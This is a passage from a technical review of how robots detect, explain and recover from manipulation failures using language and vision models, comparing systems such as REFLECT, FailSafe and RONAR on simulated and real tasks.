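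The simulator also supplied the correct objects and states, so these results provide little evidence about perception. Every RoboFail episode is a failure, so the tests can't measure how often REFLECT would explain a failure that never happened. This matters because the final question to GPT-4 presupposes that the plan was wrong. If the subgoal check misses a failed grasp, GPT-4 has to find fault with a plan that may be good.

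With real sensors, 68.8% of explanations for execution failures were correct. Without sound, this fell to 50.0%, and the share that gave the correct time of the failure fell from 93.8% to 68.8%. Sound can reveal a falling object or a burner hidden under a pot. However, the percentages imply that there were only 16 recordings, so these drops amount to three and four recordings. Removing sound made no difference for planning failures.

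Replacing the scene graphs with captions from BLIP-2, the VLM that DoReMi used, had a much larger effect, leaving only one of the 16 explanations correct. A typical caption was "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", which leaves out the open fridge and the apple in the other bowl. GPT-4 could reason well about a failure only after another program had written down the relevant predicates. Newer VLMs can process images directly, and Qi and colleagues object that converting images to symbols or code may lose the fine visual detail that reveals a subtle failure.

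### The pot that fell eight seconds earlier

One RoboFail episode shows what a monitor based on the plan could add. The robot has to boil water. It fills a pot at the sink, picks it up again and moves towards the fourth burner. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Action | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | The pot is in the gripper |
| 00:36 | Move to fourth burner | The gripper is empty, the pot is on a countertop and empty, and "something drops" |
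| 00:38–00:43 | Move to fourth burner | The gripper is empty |
| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | The gripper is empty |

REFLECT finds the failure at 00:44, because that is when the next subgoal ends. GPT-4 then correctly traces the failure back to the drop at 00:36.

A monitor that checks the conditions a robot still needs could have raised the alarm at 00:36. The drone monitor by Kvarnström and colleagues would check "pot in hand" with every new reading until the robot started to put the pot down. It wouldn't need better perception than REFLECT's, since the log entry for 00:36 already includes the empty gripper. REFLECT analyses a run only after it ends, but the same scene graphs could support this check while the robot is moving.

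The plan would also help with recovery. The log lists the fallen pot as empty, so if the robot picked it up and carried on, it would put an empty pot on the stove. A kernel for any point after the filling step would contain "pot filled", which is now false. With a suitable action model, PLANEX1's search would go back to the first step, and the robot would fill the pot again. GPT-4's explanation mentions that the robot dropped a pot filled with water, but not that the pot is now empty. REFLECT's correction planner also receives the current state, so it might still detect that the pot is empty.

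Neither method identifies why the pot fell. The grip may have been too weak for the extra weight of the water, in which case a refilled pot will fall again. Liu and colleagues note that REFLECT is less effective for such low-level control failures, because its log contains objects, states and relations but little about movement.

### Corrections that a robot can carry out

A correct explanation may still be useless to the policy that moves the arm. For example, "Move the gripper left to align with the cube" doesn't specify how far. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), which presents the ViFailback collection, adds that text corrections do little for recovery because current vision-language-action policies don't reliably follow instructions.

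Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, therefore trained a VLM to output the corrective movement along with the type of failure. They generated the training data in a simulator:

1. A motion planner produces a successful movement through several positions.
2. A program shifts or rotates the gripper at one of them, or makes the arm freeze for a while. It keeps the run if the task then fails.
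3. It pairs a position from the failed run with one from the successful run. The difference between them is a candidate correction.
4. The simulator moves the arm to the wrong position, applies the correction and continues the task. The program keeps the correction only if the task now succeeds.

This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. The fourth step is the most valuable part of the method because it requires the correction to work, rather than relying on a person to find an explanation convincing.

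During execution, the trained model checks the robot after every ten steps and moves the arm itself if it detects a failure. The policy then takes over again. Each average in this table covers 75 simulated runs:

| Policy | Alone | With FailSafe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% |

The gain is 17 runs for OpenVLA but only three for π0-FAST. FailSafe also raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 53.3% to 70.7% on tasks with objects that weren't in FailSafe's training data. The experiments don't test whether naming the type of failure helped, since the policy receives a movement and not an explanation.

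General VLMs of the time did badly on the same kind of failure:

| Model | Correct verdict | Correct type of failure | Similarity to the reference correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 14% | −0.01 |
| FailSafe's VLM | 91% | 84% | 0.65 |

A similarity of 1 means that the correction points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means that it is no better than a random one. GPT-4o and Gemini both scored lower on their verdicts than the 76% they would have got by always answering "failure". That figure follows from the 24% scored by a fourth model, which always answered "no failure". Lin and colleagues nevertheless consider the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini reasonably good. Both models have since had several successors, and the trained model had the advantage of learning from the same tasks and kinds of failure.

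FailSafe handles only movement errors. If the robot picks up the wrong cube, shifting the gripper slightly won't help, and the robot needs an explanation that a planner can use.

### Facts from inside the robot

Many causes of failure aren't visible from outside the robot. The robot may have misjudged its position, for example, or its stored model may be wrong about what it is holding. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, present RONAR, which gives a language model summaries of the robot's joints and plan as well as its surroundings. The plan summary includes the outcomes of earlier subgoals, so the language model can connect a failure to something that happened several steps earlier.

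RONAR was compared with REFLECT on 70 runs of household tasks by a real mobile robot, with both using GPT-4o. RONAR did about 11% better at explaining failures and at recognising risks before a failure, and about the same at finding the time of the failure. It was also 19% better at explaining failures than a version of itself that used only vision. But when GPT-4o received all the raw sensor readings without the intermediate summaries, its explanations were worse. In a separate study with 24 people, RONAR's summaries helped participants find and explain failures more accurately than video alone, while raw readings didn't. All the robot data came from one robot in one home.

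*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) makes more use of the robot's own records. A language model retrieves information from the robot's modules, including its symbolic state, and explains it to the user. In the tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object. When the stored state contained an error, its explanations were correct in 79% of cases, and 78% of its recovery suggestions were correct. A VLM given only the images did considerably worse in all the tests. This is some of the best evidence for keeping explicit predicates even when a language model writes the explanation. If the robot won't pour because its symbolic state lists the bottle as closed, a camera image of the open bottle doesn't show why.

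### Checking the stated cause

A logical diagnosis is derived from a model, so it can include only causes that someone put in that model. Fichtner's program would need an extra rule to infer that Sylvia refused the book because she already owned a copy. A language model could suggest that explanation without any preparation, but it could suggest it just as fluently when the real reason was that Steffen had the book.

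The usual scores don't distinguish a true explanation of a failure from one that only sounds true. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a study of failures in two-armed robots, reports that existing systems rate an explanation with a classifier or by its similarity to a reference text. It identifies none that compares the explanation with the information inside the model. The study applies simple classifiers to the model's internal signals to test whether the model had information about the cause that its answer left out.

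A detector can also change its explanation to fit its verdict. In one example, ARMOR, the detector that revises its own answers, first gave a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. In the next round it made the explanation agree with the verdict, but the explanation became accurate only in a later round. Qi and colleagues report that explanations tend to follow the verdict, which is usually the more reliable of the two. If the verdict is a false alarm, though, the same process could produce a consistent explanation of a failure that never happened.

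A robot could combine the two approaches by having a language model suggest causes, such as a child or a wet handle, and a program reject those that don't fit the log. For the pot, "the robot never picked it up" contradicts the entry for 00:34, while "the robot dropped it on the way" fits every entry. An action model would make the test stricter, because the program could simulate each suggested cause and compare the predicted observations with the real ones, as Coruhlu's program does for broken parts.

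The test can't distinguish between causes that would produce the same observations. A weak grip and a wet handle would both result in an empty gripper and the sound of a falling pot. To tell them apart, the robot would have to act, for example by drying the handle and lifting the filled pot a few centimetres above the sink before carrying it across the kitchen again.
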